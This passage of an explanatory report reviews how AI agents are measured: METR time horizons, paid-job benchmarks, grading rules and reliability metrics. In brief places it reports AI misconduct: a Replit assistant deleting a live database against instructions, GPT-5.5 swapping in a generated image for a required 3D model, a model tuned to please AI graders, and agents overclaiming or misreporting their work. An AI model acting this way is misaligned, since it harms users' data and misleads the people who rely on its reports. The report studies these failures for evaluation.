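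Errors in the estimated human times affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon halves, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. METR also averages only the successful attempts, and counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

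The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects mainly to how people read the chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the May 2026 update, he points out that 50% is a low bar, that the tasks are all software, and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. He also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, rather than from larger models. The source of the progress matters for predicting future gains, but not much to someone who wants a job done, since they will use the tools too.

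METR responds that horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar pace to those at 50%, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It hasn't measured a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So Marcus is right that the chart contains no evidence about near-perfect performance, and METR is extrapolating.

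*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, arguing that AI has no good measure on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The time horizon is measured in hours, but these are hours of human working time, so going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller step for an AI system than going from eight to sixteen.

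METR's curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take a human. The statistician William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the relationship without assuming its shape. He found that tasks of about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes. This probably makes some of the growth before 2025 look more impressive than it was. It matters less for the readings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are all above half an hour.

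### Work that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

For nearly all of the horizons above, a program decided whether the agent succeeded. METR's original paper lists ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length. Automatic scoring restricts the tasks to answers in a fixed format and leaves little room for judgement. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake heavily. In the same paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

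In August 2025, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when their work was reviewed as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Code that scored well often wasn't ready for use because it lacked proper tests, was badly formatted or had other faults that the scoring program didn't check for. METR thought this helped explain why AI tools were speeding programmers up less than the tools' test scores suggested.

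A larger check followed in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives an agent a reported problem from a real software project and runs the project's tests on its solution. METR's researchers asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to judge solutions that had passed these tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

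If METR's own tasks had the same acceptance rate, an agent working at its 50% horizon would pass the tests in half of its attempts and produce something a maintainer would accept in about a quarter. This is only a rough illustration, because the two sets of tasks are different, and it probably understates what the agents can do. A programmer whose code comes back with comments can fix it and resubmit it, and METR says the agents' results might improve with human feedback or a better setup. But that feedback takes a person's time, which the time horizon doesn't include.

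### Measuring work that has no pass mark

Extending the original method much further may not be worthwhile. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so a suite of self-contained tasks would resemble real jobs less as the tasks got longer. Paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem is also slow and expensive. The post suggests calibrating AI systems against known cases and having them estimate how long tasks would take people, or using records of real work. Many of the proposed replacements wouldn't produce a figure in hours.

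METR tried one of these in July 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers produce the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent produces more, and with a larger one people do. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

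Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is a narrow basis for general claims. But the method counts partial progress and accounts for the fact that people spend most of their time on ideas that don't work.

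For the November report, METR also gave models work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs better than borderline useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at these hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level than in coding. This is partly because training by rewarding correct answers suits coding much better than choosing a promising research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

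## Testing AI on whole paid jobs

A scoring program can't judge most of the work people pay for. A person usually has to open a logo, floor plan or legal memo to see whether it is any good. To test AI on such work, researchers collect jobs like those professionals are paid to do, often ones a professional has already completed. They give an AI agent the instructions and files, then judge the finished product by a fixed rule.

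In 2026 the same model scored 82% on one test of practical work and 6% on another because the tests used different scoring rules and different jobs.

### Where the jobs come from and who judges them

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animated adverts and audio mixing. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The jobs took 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200.

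Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried a checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because almost everything failed in the first round. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every delivery marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

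A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, created *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) to test AI without needing human judges. The team collected 1,490 assignments in 55 fields, many of them based on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. A program scores most of the AI's work against the expert's own result. For example, when the assignment is to plan the path of a cutting machine, the program gives zero to any path that makes the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is, and scores the other paths for precision.

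This makes the scoring consistent, but it excludes work that depends on taste. The team would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nothing in the result can be checked objectively, but it would accept a task to copy an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original.

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is closer to ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

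The recruitment company Mercor built the fourth test, *APEX-Agents* (2026), with investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. They created 33 simulated projects full of files and wrote 480 tasks that they estimated would take an experienced person one to two hours each. A model grades each result against a list of criteria. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), the score is the share of criteria met, but a pass requires meeting all of them.

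### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

The clearest record of progress is on the freelance projects.

| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, a commercial agent | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
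| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first row comes from Mazeika and colleagues, the July figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Progress was slow at first. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.75% and Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%. In early 2026, it was fair to say that AI failed at more than 95% of freelance jobs, but that figure is now badly out of date.

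Small differences in the table mean little. With 240 projects, the half-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 is a single project. The jump to 41.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise by July came from a better setup. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July, agents had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. A business can use the same setup, so the gain is real for users, but the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

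In June 2026, the best system on Agents' Last Exam was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's agent Codex, which fully completed 24.0% of the public assignments. No system completed more than one of the 38 assignments in the hardest tier. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a new high score, with GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Fable 5.2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), that lead is in partial credit, and the two companies' scores cover slightly different sets of assignments, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable. A lead in partial credit doesn't show how many assignments a client could use as delivered.

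In October 2025, agents were failing at more than 97% of the freelance projects, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models on GDPval were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested on it, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. The two versions use different projects, so their results don't form one trend.

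The best agent on APEX-Agents passed 24.0% of tasks in January 2026, before the GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 models existed. That score is a starting point for measuring progress rather than a guide to what AI can do today. AutomationBench is a more current test of business work. *ShellBench* (2026) describes it as 600 workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records planted among the real ones. Anthropic reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

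### One market report under different grading rules

Suppose the electric-bicycle company from earlier commissions its report on Portugal, and the brief has ten requirements. An agent delivers a well-written report that meets nine of them. The tenth is that all prices include sales tax, but the agent left it out for a quarter of the shops.

The result of a test can depend on how the work is graded. For example, an AI's report with a tax error can score 90% with partial credit but fail under all-or-nothing grading. An expert who compares it with a freelancer's report, without knowing who wrote which, may well prefer the AI's report if the freelancer got the tax right but wrote a muddled recommendation.

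Each of these rules is useful for a different purpose. Partial credit shows how much of the job is done, which helps someone who plans to finish it herself. All-or-nothing grading shows whether she could use the report as it is. The comparison shows whether she would have been better off hiring the freelancer, and it is the only one of the three that allows for professionals making mistakes too. However, a report can win the comparison even if both are poor.

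The gap between the first two rules grows with the number of requirements. If failures are independent, an agent that meets 90% of requirements would meet all of them on a ten-requirement job only 35% of the time (0.9^10). *ShellBench* mentions another professional test with 14,284 criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. If a pass required all of them, an agent that met 99% of the criteria would pass only about half the time under the same assumption. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same jobs, which makes the gap smaller.

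Some all-or-nothing rules apply only to the errors that would do the most damage. IBTimes UK reports that on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces the score on the main measure to zero. A law firm would probably treat such an error just as seriously. Other strict rules reject work that a person would accept. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a customer-support test on which an agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it in a nonstandard form. The form matters mainly when another program, rather than a colleague, has to read the record.

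The rule can even change which model comes first. Anthropic reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Gemini 4 Carbon meets slightly more of the criteria than Claude Opus 5.5, 61.8% against 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1611 on the test's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus 5.5 about three times in four.

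### Why one model scored both 82% and 6%

GPT-5.5 shows how much these choices matter, because several groups tested it in 2026, each time running in Codex.

| Work and grading rule | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, typed computer commands checked by a program | 82% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier, partial credit | 64.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tier, fully completed | 38.1% |
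| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier, partial credit | 11.2% |
| Remote Labor Index, acceptable to a client | 6.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier, fully completed | 0% |

The drop from 64.7% to 38.1% comes entirely from the grading rule, since both figures describe the same runs. The other differences come at least partly from the work.

File types and software probably account for much of the difference between tests. Terminal-Bench tasks are done with text commands, which suit a language model well. Freelance projects often need video, sound or 3D models, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check such work and fix their mistakes. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public assignments are meant for graphical software, but agents mostly wrote scripts instead.

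AI's results also depend on how complete the brief is. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that GDPval's detailed task descriptions make AI look more capable than it would on real freelance jobs, where briefs leave out a lot. GDPval's own results support this, because models did better when they had more context. A manager can therefore get better results by writing a more complete brief.

In early 2026, the best score was 24% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take an hour or two, and about 4% on the freelance projects, which average nearly 29 hours. The difference probably has more to do with the type of work than with its length. METR's time horizons assume that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety looked for that pattern among the freelance projects and didn't find it. Models did no worse on the projects that had taken professionals longest, and if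 anything did slightly better. They couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A short job therefore isn't necessarily a safe one to hand over.

### How jobs fail and which ones succeed

For the first round of freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work. One delivery could have several faults.

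| Fault | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these faults were so obvious that anyone could reject the work at a glance. A video ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes, drawings looked like a child's, and a house looked different from one view to the next.

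By July 2026 the faults were subtler. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of the original emerald cut. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models and could pass for professional work at first sight, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's projects in detail (the ring, an animated advert for a tree-care company and a bathroom redesign) and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

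GPT-5.5's bathroom was worse in a more worrying way. The client wanted a realistic picture of the redesigned room, which a designer would normally make from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and discovered the problem later, perhaps when a builder asked for the model.

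An AI judge can make the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one to save money on human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their overall pass rate on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. It still ranked the models well, so it could help track progress but not measure how much work a client would accept. Checking a 3D project properly requires operating the software it was made with, which is one of the things agents do worst.

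This is a reason for caution about any test judged by a model, including APEX-Agents, although a model may judge better with a specific list of criteria than when it has to assess the work as a client would. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one user's impression, and he also says the model solves extremely hard problems. But if he is right about the grading, scores from AI judges would rise faster than clients' satisfaction.

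On their specialist assignments, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the assignment or choosing the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge more than poor execution. Scores also differed widely by field. Averaged over several agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 earned about 55% to 85% of the available credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education.

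The freelance jobs that AI did well in the first round included separating a singer's voice from the backing track, making sound effects for a retro game, designing logos and adverts, writing reports, and coding interactive charts. Most of these involve text, code, or a single image or sound, so the agent had fewer parts to keep consistent. They also tended to be cheap. In that round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the money, or $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost.

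### How much of a real job the tests leave out

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave a lot of work untested. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a February review from the research group Epoch AI, covers three of them: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on these to be more useful. But they share Lee's reservation about benchmarks in general, that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

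The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. As in METR's check with software maintainers, the agent can't revise its work after a client's comments. The automation rate may therefore understate what AI can do with a person's help, even as it overstates how much of a freelancer's whole job AI could take over.

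Hands-on trials can include some of what the tests leave out, though they have no fixed rule for success. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, describes several in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing). From a single prompt, Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, working out how the device operated from the code of two apps. Mollick thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and have become harder to describe.

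Mollick also told the AI to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. Mollick could inspect all of that immediately, but it would take months to find out whether sellers would pay for the newsletter.

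## Measuring whether AI succeeds every time

The tests of paid jobs measure how often an agent succeeds on average. A company that gives an agent the same job every month also needs to know whether it will succeed every month, which an average can't show. The average also doesn't show what happens when the agent fails. One agent might flag the problem and leave the files untouched, while another with the same success rate might report success anyway and occasionally delete something.

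In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and several others. The team, at Princeton University, borrowed its approach from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, where engineers judge a system on several properties at once. It chose four for AI agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

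### Four parts of reliability

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers run each task several times and work out *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the mean of one simple score over all *N* tasks:

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

A task on which the agent succeeds in half its runs scores 0, because the result of the next run is unpredictable. Success in nine runs out of ten scores 0.8², or 0.64. Ten out of ten scores 1, but so does zero out of ten, because an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent. The score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate. The team also measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run, since unpredictable costs are hard to budget for.

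To measure robustness, the researchers change the conditions and divide the new success rate by the normal one, capping the result at 1. They make tools fail at random 20% of the time, alter details such as date formats, and reword each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. If success drops from 80% to 60% when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the agent scores 0.75.

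For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. Calibration measures whether tasks rated at, say, 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the ratings which results to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

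The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. That score looks excellent even if one of those tasks exposed every customer's address. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

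### Fifteen models on two tests

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. In November 2026 the 15 agents covered these ranges, averaged over the two tests:

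| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

An outcome consistency of 0.85, typical of the best agents, means that roughly four-fifths of tasks ended the same way in all five runs. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents usually handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction.

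Calibration has improved a lot in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The agent with the highest success rate scored only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for finding the fifth of tasks it got wrong. An agent's description of its own work can also mislead. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models reviewed sets of files in 1,200 runs. Agents told to split the work among helper agents read more of the material, but the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

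Agents now break rules less often, and most violations do little damage. But the most common violations are still wrong charges and refunds, which are about the worst errors for a company that wants an agent to handle refunds on its own.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models on the tracker, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models.

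The improvement looks small partly because of the scale. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 overall, largely because it fails consistently and broken tools don't affect it much, which left little room for improvement. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the weakest agent's shortfall of 0.31. An early version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, and some agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers. The final paper fixes both problems, but it covers only two tests, with one software setup for each.

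Newer models are much more consistent on small, well-defined tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Fable 5 got full marks in every run of four such tasks, including one on removing duplicates. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed the duplicate-removal task in four of ten runs.

### Succeeding eight times out of eight

For repeated work, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts, which researchers write as pass^*k*, is a more direct measure than a consistency score. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, pass^*k* equals *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has an 81% chance of succeeding in two attempts out of two, a 66% chance in four out of four and a 43% chance in eight out of eight. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a 98.7% chance of success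 on each attempt.

Assuming that runs are independent is pessimistic. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a randomly chosen task is still 90%. Real agents fall somewhere between independence and this complete consistency. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, in Drew Nguyen and William Fithian's analysis of METR's data, repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

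Zhao also cites an estimate of the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in four attempts in a row. It is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single attempts. If runs were independent and tasks equally hard, a 50% chance of four successes would require an 84% success rate on each run. The horizon should then shrink by more than it does when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, a change that shortened METR's horizons four- to sixfold in 2025. The estimated reduction is much smaller because agents tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

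A company with one recurring job can run it several times to find out which kind it is, but the result may not stay valid. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a change of model, instructions or tools can invalidate earlier evidence and require retesting of whatever the change affects. An online AI service that updates its model every few months would need retesting just as often.

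Agents have more trouble succeeding repeatedly when each step builds on the one before. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents a series of requests on the same project. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds when it started each one from a correct version of the earlier work, but it completed only 42.3% of whole projects. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, passed slightly more single rounds (78.9%) but completed only 34.6% of projects, so choosing between them by single-round score would have meant picking the model that completed fewer projects.

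### A constant risk of failure

If a long task is a chain of short ones, the same arithmetic can predict how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. An agent that gets through an hour's work with probability *q* then gets through two hours with probability *q*², and doubling the length always squares the chance of success. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

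0.5^(*t*/*T*)

The 50% horizon is thus a half-life, as with a radioactive atom. Solving for *t* gives the longest task that an agent can finish at any success rate *p*, which is *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. With *T* at 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported in November 2026, the model predicts:

| Success rate required | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
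| 80% | about 1/3 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person more than three days of work might therefore be 99% reliable only on jobs that take minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, the faster pace METR reported in November, the delay would be just under two years.

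The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task, which is often too harsh. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) uses a similar assumption but notes that one wrong fact usually doesn't ruin a long piece of work. An agent can also notice a mistake and fix it. Ord found that people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicted, and suggested that they might be better at correcting earlier errors.

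METR's measurements don't match the formula exactly either. The formula predicts that an 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than a 50% one, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it was four to six times shorter. Ord thought the fourfold gap for the best model of the time was within the margin of error.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*a*), to METR's data. When *a* is 1, the curve is the constant-rate model, and when *a* is below 1, the risk of failure is highest early in the task and then falls. Hamilton's estimates of *a* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people was about 0.37. For the same 50% horizon, a lower *a* means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones.

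The choice of curve matters far more near 99% success than near 50%, where it makes little difference. The three versions below all have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last is METR's logistic curve, with its 80% horizon set to one-fifth of its 50% horizon to match the 2025 results.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling risk, *a* = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |
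| METR's logistic curve | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |

Ord reports an even wider gap when he fits the logistic and falling-risk curves to the data, with 99% horizons that differ 20-fold. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but he prefers the falling-risk curve because he considers it more plausible before taking the data into account. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Zhao showed in November 2026 that a falling curve doesn't even prove that the risk falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and 100 hours on the rest. It fails about 25% of all tasks in the first hour. Between the tenth and eleventh hours, it fails less than 1% of the tasks that remain, because it has already failed almost all the hard ones. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a 2025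 footnote.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. When Zhao applied this method to METR's public data, no model showed clear signs that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence leaned towards a rising risk, as would happen if errors accumulated. That result depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and it is much weaker in the newer release when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people actually timed. Long tasks may instead be harder for AI than their length suggests. The constant-rate formula is still a useful rule of thumb for moderate success rates, but its 23-minute estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

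### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Direct measurement would settle the argument over curves, but it would take many tasks. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on tasks of a given length, the agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of that length without a failure, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. METR's newer public data contain 228 tasks across all lengths. In 2025 METR wrote that it had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

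The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% have wrong answer keys or impossible instructions, a flawless agent scores 98% and appears to miss the target. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing those tasks made most agents look more predictable, since an agent seems overconfident when it is sure of a correct solution that a wrong answer key counts as a failure.

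A company that does the same small job thousands of times can measure such high success rates from its own records, which will contain enough attempts to count the failures.

### Rare, large errors in edited documents

A study of document editing shows how AI can fail when nobody checks its work. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research collected real files from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystal structures, and had 19 models edit them repeatedly.

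Scoring such edits normally requires a correct version of every result. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse. In one example, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. A program compares the content before and after this round trip. It ignores harmless changes, such as writing "0.2 kg" of butter instead of "200 g", but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. Ten round trips make 20 edits.

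| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The average scores fall gradually, but in single runs, models return the document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 percentage points or more in one. Laban and colleagues count any drop of at least 10 points as a critical failure, and these failures account for about 80% of the damage. Stronger models make about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their large losses come later and less often. The damage from stronger models is also harder to spot, because weaker models mostly delete content while the best ones mostly leave it in place with mistakes.

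This makes spot checks risky. Someone who checks only the first two edits and finds them nearly perfect has a fair chance of missing a later edit that ruins the file. Early results are also a poor guide to which model will do better over many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

Models kept less of the content in longer documents. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from its input raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. The field had the largest effect. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost no content over 20 edits, but across all 52 fields, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11.

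Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the test a deliberate stress test and warns against reading it as a measure of how useful AI is at work. Few offices would allow 20 major edits to a file without anyone opening it. The test also measures only whether content survives, not whether users were happy with the result.

The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so the study doesn't directly measure how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra perform. The share of a document that OpenAI's models kept rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's best models probably keep more than three-quarters. The exact share is unknown, and even 95% would be poor for an accountant's ledger.

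### Retries, automatic checks and better software

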